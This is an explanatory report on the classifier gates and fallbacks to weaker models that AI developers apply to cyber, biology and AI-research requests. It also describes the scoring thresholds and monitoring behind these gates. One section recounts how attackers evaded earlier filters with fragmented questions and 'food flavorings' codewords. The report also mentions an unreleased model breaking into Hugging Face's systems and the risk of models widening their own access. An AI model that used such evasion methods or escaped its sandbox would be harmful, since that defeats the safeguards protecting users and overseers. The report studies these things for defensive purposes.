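# Safety gates that downgrade a deployed AI model in high-stakes work: production databases, machine-learning research and financial systems

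## What these gates are and which ones exist

A safety gate is an automated check that decides whether a deployed AI model, meaning one already available to the public or paying customers, may handle a request at full capability. If the check flags a request as too risky, the system either stops it or passes it to a less capable model. Developers use different terms for this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the check a classifier and the switch to the other model a fallback, while OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, refers to safety checks.

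Mistakes and misuse do the most harm when a model works on a company's production database (the live one its business runs on), on research into the most advanced machine-learning models, or on a financial system such as a payment service. Of these three areas, developers' published documents show a downgrade only for frontier AI research, where the subject of the request triggers it, regardless of which systems the model can access.

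### An assistant with a customer database

An online retailer might give its engineers a coding assistant, a language model that writes and runs programs. To find out why some orders are going missing, the engineers might connect the assistant to the live customer database, which holds names, addresses and past purchases.

A model's tool access is the set of outside systems it can read or act on. Here that means the database, but in another firm it might mean a code repository or a payment service. The model reaches the database through a connector, which is software that carries the assistant's queries to the database and returns the results. The connector also gives the model a description of the database that lists the operations available to the model.

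A classifier is a separate automated system that scores text, or a model's internal activity, for signs of a restricted use. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and keep the main model from responding. A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

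According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users, the classifier checks everything that reaches the model, including files, web search results, stored memory and whatever comes in through connectors. A customer record that the assistant fetches could therefore set off the gate even though the engineer typed nothing unusual. The connection itself does not appear among the triggers. Order notes at a laboratory supplier may be full of mentions of toxins and viruses, but the same connector to the same kind of database at a shoe company should give the classifier nothing to flag.

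### Five responses that are easy to confuse

Suppose one of the engineers suspects that the database's login page has a security hole and asks the assistant for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the hole, to prove it to a manager. Five things might interfere with this request.

The model itself may refuse a request because of its training. No gate is involved, since the model that declines is the same one that would have done the work.

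With a block, the classifier steps in and no model answers at all. (Anthropic's help pages use "blocked" more loosely, for any request that a classifier stops, including those that another model then answers. Here a block means a full stop.)

A fallback, or downgrade, sends the flagged request to a less capable model. On Claude Fable 5, the engineer's request would probably go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the engineer would see a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the engineer still might not get an exploit. Anthropic turns fallback on by default in its own apps, but a company that builds an assistant on the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, has to opt in and configure it. If the online shop never did so, its engineer's request would be blocked instead.

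With silent degradation, the user gets worse help from the model on flagged work and isn't told. This response is the hardest to notice and has angered users most. The engineer would receive an exploit that doesn't run, and might well conclude that the model isn't capable enough or that the original suspicion about the login page was wrong. Anthropic applied a restriction of this sort to some AI-research requests when it launched Fable 5, but dropped the secrecy within days.

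A permission, by contrast, is a limit that the outside system enforces on what the model may read, change or spend, whichever model is running. If the company gives the assistant a read-only database account, for example, even the strongest model can't use it to delete customer records. Grace Adamson, product marketing manager at the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, said in TechRadar's *The reality is that not every task requires the most advanced* that Snowflake's controls, including masking (hiding sensitive fields), apply to any model that handles a request. A permission doesn't depend on an assessment of the user's purpose, so it protects the records even when a classifier has missed the danger. However, it can't stop the engineer from copying out an exploit and running it somewhere else.

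The word "fallback" is also used for model switches unrelated to safety. *Model routing*, a guide to Google's command-line coding tool Gemini CLI, describes a fallback that happens when the chosen model hits a usage quota or a server error. Snowflake's routing service sends simple tasks to cheaper models to save money. Both may give work to a weaker model, but neither counts as a safety gate because neither switches models because a request was judged dangerous.

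### How blocks turned into downgrades

The earlier gates stopped requests and left the user to find another model. OpenAI added classifiers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its developer guide, *Safety checks*, describes escalating penalties but doesn't mention switching users to a weaker model. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if those fail, the user receives nothing. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If it carries on, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also cut off a single end user if the developer has assigned that user an identifier. The guide currently ties these restrictions on individuals to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

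Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, came closer to a downgrade. Its filters blocked requests they flagged as related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised customers whose requests were blocked to use the previous model, Sonnet 4. It suggested that they write their own software to detect a block, retry on Sonnet 4 and keep a log. It also warned that encoded data, such as hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes, could set off the filters by mistake. Coding assistants routinely handle commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify each saved version of a program.

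A forerunner of the automatic downgrade may have rerouted suspected cyber requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI's guide to its safety checks does not mention the rerouting, and the table below leaves it out.

Anthropic introduced the automatic version on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Two months earlier, it had given a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms. With Fable 5, it tried to offer that level of ability to everyone. Anthropic was worried about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Much of the work in question is dual-use, meaning that the same answer can help a security team or a criminal. Anthropic therefore sent requests on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing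 one) to Opus 4.8. This is a capability-triggered gate, one that a developer adds because testing has shown a dangerous ability. Anthropic admitted that it had set the checks cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. It said they fired in under 5 per cent of sessions, but that is an average across all users and a poor guide to how often a biologist would trigger them.

Frontier AI research was a fourth subject, and the only one Anthropic at first handled silently. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that the company had changed this policy after protests from researchers and developers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced Anthropic's notice that flagged requests would from then on visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

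Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and then restored it. For Fable 5's return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to counter a reported way around the cyber gate. On 6 August it updated the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as the fallback for biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist whose request is flagged gets a better substitute than in June.

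By September 2026 Anthropic had extended the scheme to its Opus line, with a different set of gates for each model. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on riskier cyber requests, such as penetration testing (a staged attack on a system to find its weaknesses). It has no fallback for biology, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks in that field. Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology and a few AI-research tasks to Opus 5, so a model that is restricted in one subject can still be the fallback in another.

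Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, it was first available only to trusted cyber defenders through a scheme named Fairwind, with paying customers to follow. This is a verified access programme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions or, in Argon's case, earlier access to the model. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report's main finding was that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's danger thresholds for cyberattacks and biological information. The safeguards he lists include several types of classifier, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and action against the accounts of people who misuse it. He does not mention a weaker model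 that takes over flagged requests, so it is unclear whether Argon has one.

The newest model with such gates is Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the Fable version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the fallback models, which have not changed, and cites a company figure of about 55 per cent fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 in early testing. It also reports a new method for AI research. During training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, leaving it roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those skills. This limit is not a gate, because it applies to every request and there is no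 stronger version to switch off. It is unclear whether a classifier for AI research still runs as well.

### The gates side by side

The rows on Claude models up to Opus 5.5 are based on Anthropic's help pages and launch notices, and those on Fable 5.2 are based on Help Net Security. In the Claude rows, "fallback" describes the default in Anthropic's own apps. API customers have to set it up themselves.

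| Developer | Model | Subject that sets off the gate | Response | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and later | Chiefly suspicious biological or chemical activity | Delay, error, loss of access | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Block | None automatic; advice to retry on Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Fallback | Opus 4.8 |
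| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Fallback | Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 at launch) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Distillation | Fallback | Opus 4.8 at launch |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Frontier AI research | Fallback (silent degradation at launch) | Opus 4.8, as of June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Fallback | Opus 4.8 |
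| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Fallback | Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology | Fallback | Opus 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier AI research | Fallback | Opus 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Distillation | Block | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | High-risk cybersecurity | Fallback | Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Most biology research | Fallback | Opus 5 |
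| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Misuse, with cyber and biology the main concerns | Classifiers, account enforcement, limited early access | None confirmed |

Every confirmed automatic downgrade in the table is Anthropic's. The discussion of downgrades below therefore mostly describes that company's choices, which should not be taken as an industry standard.

### Which of the three kinds of access has a gate

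Frontier AI research has a narrow gate. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic lists distributed training infrastructure (the systems that spread the training of one model over many machines), the design of specialised AI chips, and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is the low-level program that makes a chip carry out a particular mathematical operation. Most machine-learning work is well outside that list. If the online shop's engineers ask their assistant to use the production database to train a small model that predicts which customers will leave, that is machine learning, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it should trigger the gate.

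There is no documented gate for production databases. The gates on Anthropic's help pages cover cybersecurity, biology, distillation and frontier AI research. A database request can fall under cybersecurity if it involves an attack, as the engineer's exploit did. An instruction to delete every customer record falls under none of the four subjects, though it could quickly ruin the company. Giving the model a read-only account would prevent the deletion.

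Financial systems have no documented gate either, and developers are actively seeking customers in finance. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 advertised the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark from Hebbia, which makes AI tools for financial firms, and strong results on trading analysis at the trading firm IMC. The investment firm Bridgewater and the payments company Stripe are among the first to try a new Anthropic monitoring feature, which Help Net Security describes as automated checks on prompts and responses kept in the customer's own infrastructure. The feature monitors for misuse in general, and nothing in the description makes a connection to a financial system a reason to switch models.

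The closest commercial product to such a gate is probably the Snowflake service, which runs alongside a company's data and chooses between stronger and weaker models. It chooses by quality, speed and cost, so it would tend to send a sensitive but difficult query to the stronger model, whereas a safety gate would send it to the weaker one.

The evidence for the negative finding is fairly strong for Anthropic, which lists its gated subjects and asks users to report any block that seems unrelated to them. It is weaker for OpenAI and Google, whose public descriptions are less specific about what their classifiers cover. A bank could also build its own downgrade, with retry software much like the kind Anthropic recommended for Sonnet 4.5, and have no reason to publish it.

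## Why restrict a model by what it can do and what it can reach

Developers justify these gates by saying that testing shows a new model has a dangerous ability, that their written policies call for safeguards on any model with that ability, and that a gate on the dangerous subjects lets them release the rest of the model. This argument is mainly about what a model can do, and less about what it can reach, such as the retailer's customer database. But OpenAI has given access more weight since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

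### From a test result to a gate

Anthropic widened Claude Fable 5's biology gate to cover most biology and chemistry requests because of what models of its class could do in tests. One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough.

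Without a gate, Anthropic could have kept the model from the public, as it had done with Mythos Preview, or released it with the dangerous abilities open to anyone. The gate let the company sell the model with those abilities restricted. Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance effectively the same as its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in sessions where no classifier fires. It also acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

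Developers often treat a model as having a dangerous ability because testing couldn't rule it out. In its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model gives significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons, and it treats its recent models as if they do. On 7 August, while preparing to release its model Astra, OpenAI announced tighter controls because it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of cyber ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed that level on 1 September, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

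This caution is reasonable, since a developer that waited for proof might not get it until a real attack. But it also makes a gate depend partly on how much doubt a company will tolerate, which is difficult for outsiders to check.

### What the three frameworks require

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, from April 2025. It covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The framework's illustrative list of safeguards against malicious users includes trained refusals, automatic blocking and identity checks,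 but not a fallback to a weaker model.

A model reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The High threshold requires safeguards against misuse for biology and cyber, but only security controls for AI self-improvement, such as strict limits on which employees can access the model. It does not require OpenAI to restrict a customer's AI research. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, at which point OpenAI must halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

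Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) comes closer to prescribing a gate. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to using classifiers at least as robust as its earlier ones, with exemptions for trusted users. Three other thresholds cover novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None of the four covers cyberattacks, so the gate that would catch the retailer's engineer asking for an exploit seems to be based on Anthropic's testing of the particular model rather than on one of these thresholds.

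Anthropic's threshold for AI research is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's planned measures at that point are mostly internal, such as logging all critical development work and having AI systems search the logs for trouble. Opus 5.5 is well short of the threshold. It scored 55.8 per cent on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 per cent. Opus 5.5 still passes some AI-research requests to an older model, a restriction the threshold alone would not require.

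Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which sets out protocols for severe risks from powerful models, is also built around levels of ability, which the company calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safety measures before a model reaches those levels, and in April 2026 it updated its announcement of the framework to add lower "tracked" levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, the lower levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) classes AI research as a loss-of-control risk, separate from misuse. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it. If the danger is that people lose control of AI development,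 controls inside the company are a more natural response than a gate on its customers.

All these policies are voluntary, and the companies that wrote them can loosen them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if others don't. Under its policy, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

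#### Tool access and financial harm

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both take into account what a model can access. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in biology if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. One of its Critical cyber thresholds refers to a "tool-augmented" model. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and some capacity to act on their own and deceive. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments and other high-stakes settings. Neither company calls for a downgrade in these passages. It is less clear how much weight Google's framework gives to tool access.

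OpenAI's framework covers financial harm only if it is severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A retailer that lost all its customer records could go bankrupt without coming near that figure. OpenAI also tracks only risks that are "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021. An engineer could accidentally delete a customer database long before then. OpenAI leaves losses of this size to its other safety measures.

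Anthropic sets its threshold at existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A collapse of the payment system might meet that threshold, but a fraudulent transfer wouldn't. The misuse chapters of Google's Argon report cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not finance. These high thresholds largely explain why the gates cover viruses and exploits but not databases and payments.

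### Why access matters as well as ability

If an engineer asks a model without tools how to empty a database table, the model returns a command that a person has to run. With a connector and permission to make changes, the model can run the same command itself. If the command names the wrong table, nobody has a chance to notice before it runs.

OpenAI has applied this reasoning to its own research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused monitoring on internal use and training of its most advanced models, because these could combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run that used tools. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

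The rule OpenAI then adopted depends on both a model's ability and its access. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or evaluated with tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. Of the documented rules, this one is the closest to a gate triggered by a connection. But it applies inside OpenAI, and it leads to monitoring rather than a switch to a weaker model. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

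Access also has the advantage that software can check it, for example by testing whether a payment service is connected to the model, regardless of what the user says. A classifier has to infer the user's intent. Evžen Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) that most safety systems that consider a user's purpose infer it from the request, which the user wrote. A criminal can claim to be a security tester, or break a harmful question into innocent ones. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, as any immunology student might.

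However, software can't always check the facts that matter. A live database and a practice copy may offer the model the same operations. A command-line tool, which lets a model run almost any program, may give it access to far more than the tool's description suggests. OpenAI knows what the connections in its own research clusters lead to, but a developer with thousands of outside customers often has only the label that a customer chose for a connection.

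A company also can't rely on restricting access alone, because a model that is good enough at hacking may be able to extend its own access. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to get around its technical restrictions could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed-off environment) alone. Similarly, the retailer's read-only database account will stop a model that tries to delete records in the ordinary way, but it offers less protection against one that can find an unknown flaw in the database software. This is probably the best argument for restricting cyber ability even where permissions are in place.

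A model's access may soon have a more formal role in safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, which OpenAI said would better reflect the environments models operate in. By November, OpenAI was judging at each stage of development whether its protections were sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access".

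### Gating by subject, by user or by connected system

Fable 5's gates depend on the subject of the request. They work without information about the person asking, so they can cover millions of strangers, but they treat the retailer's engineer and a burglar the same way if both ask for the same exploit.

With a gate by user, different people get different answers, as when Anthropic offers vetted customers Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5. Developers can also combine the two designs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

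Wybitul proposes a combination of this kind, in which a classifier assigns the model's output to a risk category and the system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no credentials, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need confirmation from an institution. In borderline cases the model would continue, with closer logging. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. Wybitul acknowledges drawbacks for privacy and equal access. An independent researcher with no institution would probably be disadvantaged. The scheme would also do little to stop a vetted user who turns malicious or someone who steals a vetted user's account.

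A gate based on connected systems would switch models whenever the assistant had access to a system such as a live database. The table shows how simple versions of all three gates would apply to the online retailer, assuming that the engineer has been vetted and that the user gate exempts vetted people from a subject gate.

| Request | Gate by subject | Gate by user | Gate by connected system |
|---|---|---|---|
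| Engineer asks for an exploit, with no tools connected | Flags it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Thief using the engineer's account asks for the same exploit | Flags it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Engineer asks the connected assistant to find missing orders | Lets it through | Lets it through | Flags it |
| Engineer tells the connected assistant to delete every record | Lets it through | Lets it through | Flags it |

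In the last row, the system gate's downgrade would achieve little, because an older model can write the command to delete records or send a payment as easily as a new one. A downgrade helps only when the harm requires ability that the weaker model lacks. An attack that starts from one connected machine and moves through a company's network might qualify. For deletions and payments, a permission or a human approval step addresses the danger more directly. In the third row, the gate would give the engineer a weaker model for a difficult but ordinary job.

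### Choosing the fallback model

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic described the fallback, Opus 4.8, as its next-most-capable model and said that an answer from it was a far better experience than a refusal. A previous-generation model is attractive as a fallback mainly because it can adequately answer most of the harmless requests that a cautious classifier catches. The developer has also already tested it, released it and fitted it with safeguards. A much older model might be safer, but users would get worse answers whenever the gate downgraded a harmless request.

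The arrangement relies on the older model lacking the dangerous ability, which a lower overall score doesn't establish. Two of Anthropic's September models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, scored 167.93 and 169.12 on the company's capability index, which combines many tests. Yet only Opus 5.5 has the broader biology safeguards, which restrict dual-use research as well as help with weapons. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. It also found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research.

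Judging each subject separately also explains why flagged cyber requests to Opus 5.5 go to a model a generation older than Opus 5, since Opus 5 has its own cyber gate.

Opus 5 filters requests for help with known weapons, but it has no biology fallback, the broader gate on dual-use research that sends flagged requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Anthropic's formal thresholds don't explain the difference between the two models. Anthropic treats both as able to help significantly with known weapons, and it judges that neither reaches the higher threshold for novel ones. The case for the switch therefore depends on a finer judgement that Opus 5 is appreciably worse at long research projects.

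Some of Anthropic's own results fit this judgement poorly. Opus 5 scored 42.4 per cent on a test of designing new proteins, and Mythos 5 scored 40.4. On a test of choosing which protein designs to try first in the laboratory, Opus 5 scored 48.0 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 48.2. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so Opus 5, the fallback that now receives Fable 5's biology requests, is about as good as Fable 5 at both tasks.

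Designing a protein falls far short of building a weapon, and these tests don't measure the long projects on which Anthropic bases its case. But the virus-shell test it cited for the gate in June was also a short prediction task. If such short tasks are dangerous, handing them to Opus 5 may remove little of the danger. The downgrade makes more sense if the danger comes from long projects, but then the virus-shell result was weaker evidence for it than it appeared.

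A developer could test the assumption more directly by giving the fallback model the same dangerous-ability tests as the new one, with the same tools, in each gated subject. It would need to repeat the tests periodically, because a model that was harmless in some subject at its release may become dangerous once users connect it to newer tools. People also keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

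## How a gate decides that a request is high-risk

A gate scores each request and compares the score with a threshold that the developer chose in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives the most detailed public account of this process, for a weapons filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has explained Fable 5's gates only in outline. Fable 5's biology gate is far broader than the Sonnet filter, but Anthropic trained the classifiers for both from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to stop.

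### One request from start to finish

Suppose the online retailer's engineer asks the coding assistant why a batch of orders never shipped. With a filter like Sonnet 4.5's, the check would run as follows:

1. The assistant's software packs the engineer's question, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any open files into one request.
2. As the model works on the request and writes its answer, a cheap check called a probe keeps scoring the model's internal activity.
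3. While the probe's score stays below a first threshold, the answer goes through to the engineer.
4. If the score passes that threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.
5. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the gate stops the answer. If not, the model carries on.

With Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, a sixth step would hand the request to the fallback model.

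Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores in step 4 with a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, which can be positive or negative. A score of zero means an estimated 50 per cent chance of harm, and higher scores mean a greater chance. The authors don't give the thresholds, so suppose the second threshold is zero and some of the order notes mention a toxin. The probe might give the exchange a score of 2. If the larger classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the gate stops the answer, even though the classifier alone would have let it through.

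A developer can set a threshold by running the classifier on ordinary conversations and choosing the cut-off that flags a fixed share of them. For several of their designs, Cunningham and colleagues aimed to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. When they tried a small classifier as the first check, they instead set its threshold so that it would send the vast majority of known attacks to the next check. A false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user.

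### Before, during or after the answer

The first version of the filter, from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered pieces of a dangerous question through a program's code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the question, which the second classifier didn't receive. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of hard science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 to 32.3 per cent, but another lowered it only to 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find disguises that still work but reduce accuracy less.

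They therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which can also work without a separate classifier for answers. It scores the prompt before the model answers, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time reading it with the preceding conversation. If the question establishes that "food flavorings" means chemical reagents, the classifier can use that information when it scores the recipe.

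A gate of this kind can fire before the user has received anything or partway through an answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* covers both cases for the Claude models that have such classifiers, and tells developers to discard partial answers as incomplete. OpenAI holds back an answer during further checks, which avoids partial answers but makes the user wait.

Some checks run after the model has answered. OpenAI lists "offline detection" as one layer of its protection against cyber misuse, after the model's own refusals and the live classifiers. Offline checks run too late to stop the answer, but they allow more time to look for patterns and can lead to action against the account.

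The timing of the gate's decision matters more when the model has tools. When the assistant queries the retailer's database, the result comes back to the model in a further request, so the gate may trigger halfway through a job. The software can discard a partly written answer, but it can't take back a payment that the model has already sent. If the model has changed only half the records in a table, someone has to work out which records it changed.

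### The user's words

The most obvious input to a gate is what the user typed. Classifiers that read this text mainly detect its subject, and which requests they flag depends on the written rules behind them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on Fable 5 in the week of its launch. The same question later got a normal response.

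The gate was probably working as Anthropic designed it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It sorts biology content into clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary, and clearly harmless requests. The gate is meant to catch the first two groups, and it also catches the third as what Anthropic calls a safety margin. That margin was very wide at launch, so a score above the threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic considers the request dangerous.

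To narrow the margin, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent.

The developer guide lists the labels that a flagged request can carry. Four of them match the subjects on Anthropic's help pages, although the guide treats distillation as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. A fifth, "general_harms", covers other areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and some refusals have no label. Refusals can therefore cover more subjects than the help pages suggest. A request involving a payment service could in principle fall under the fifth label if it broke the usage policy, for instance by asking for help with fraud,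 but the decision would still depend on the subject of the request.

### Files, memory and tool descriptions

The user's message may be a small part of what the gate scores. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, when a user of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, presses enter, the software sends the model a single request. It contains the message, the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the conversation history, any files in use and a file of project notes named CLAUDE.md. The engineer's question about missing orders might be a dozen words among many thousands.

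A gate can keep firing because of an earlier request, even after the user has turned to something else. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that switching back to the stronger model may trigger the same gate again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook, since the user rarely reads them. The connector to the retailer's database might describe an operation as "search customer orders by name, date or product". This text goes to the model with every request, even if the model doesn't use the tool. Anthropic confirms in its guide for developers that wording in a tool description can set off a classifier. The passage is about requests for the model's reasoning, which a tool might make through a field labelled "reasoning" for the model to fill in. Anthropic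 doesn't say the same of the biology and cyber classifiers there, but tool descriptions can probably set them off too, since the help page says the checks cover everything the model reads.

### The account's history

A gate that scores one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has split into innocent questions, as in Wybitul's example of the altered virus. A gate that uses the account's history can connect those questions. OpenAI says that for Astra it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations and expanded the information its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. It also applies Astra's stricter cyber limits to whole accounts rather than to single requests.

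Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" as it refines the checks on its Opus models. It doesn't name the signals or explain how much they count. This secrecy makes the signals harder to game, but a user whose account was wrongly flagged would struggle to find out why.

A user's history is less useful when a gate can't reliably tell which requests came from that user. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, requests from thousands of people may appear to OpenAI to come from a single customer. OpenAI therefore recommends that the company attach a stable code to each person's requests, such as a scrambled version of their email address. The codes are optional, and they don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's programming interfaces. OpenAI also reminds developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

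### The model's internal activity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. An activation classifier scores these numbers, which the system normally uses once and discards. The probe in Anthropic's filter is a simple activation classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to produce a score. Cunningham and colleagues got the best performance from a probe that used every layer.

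The probe needs little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. The paper's example is Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. For the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

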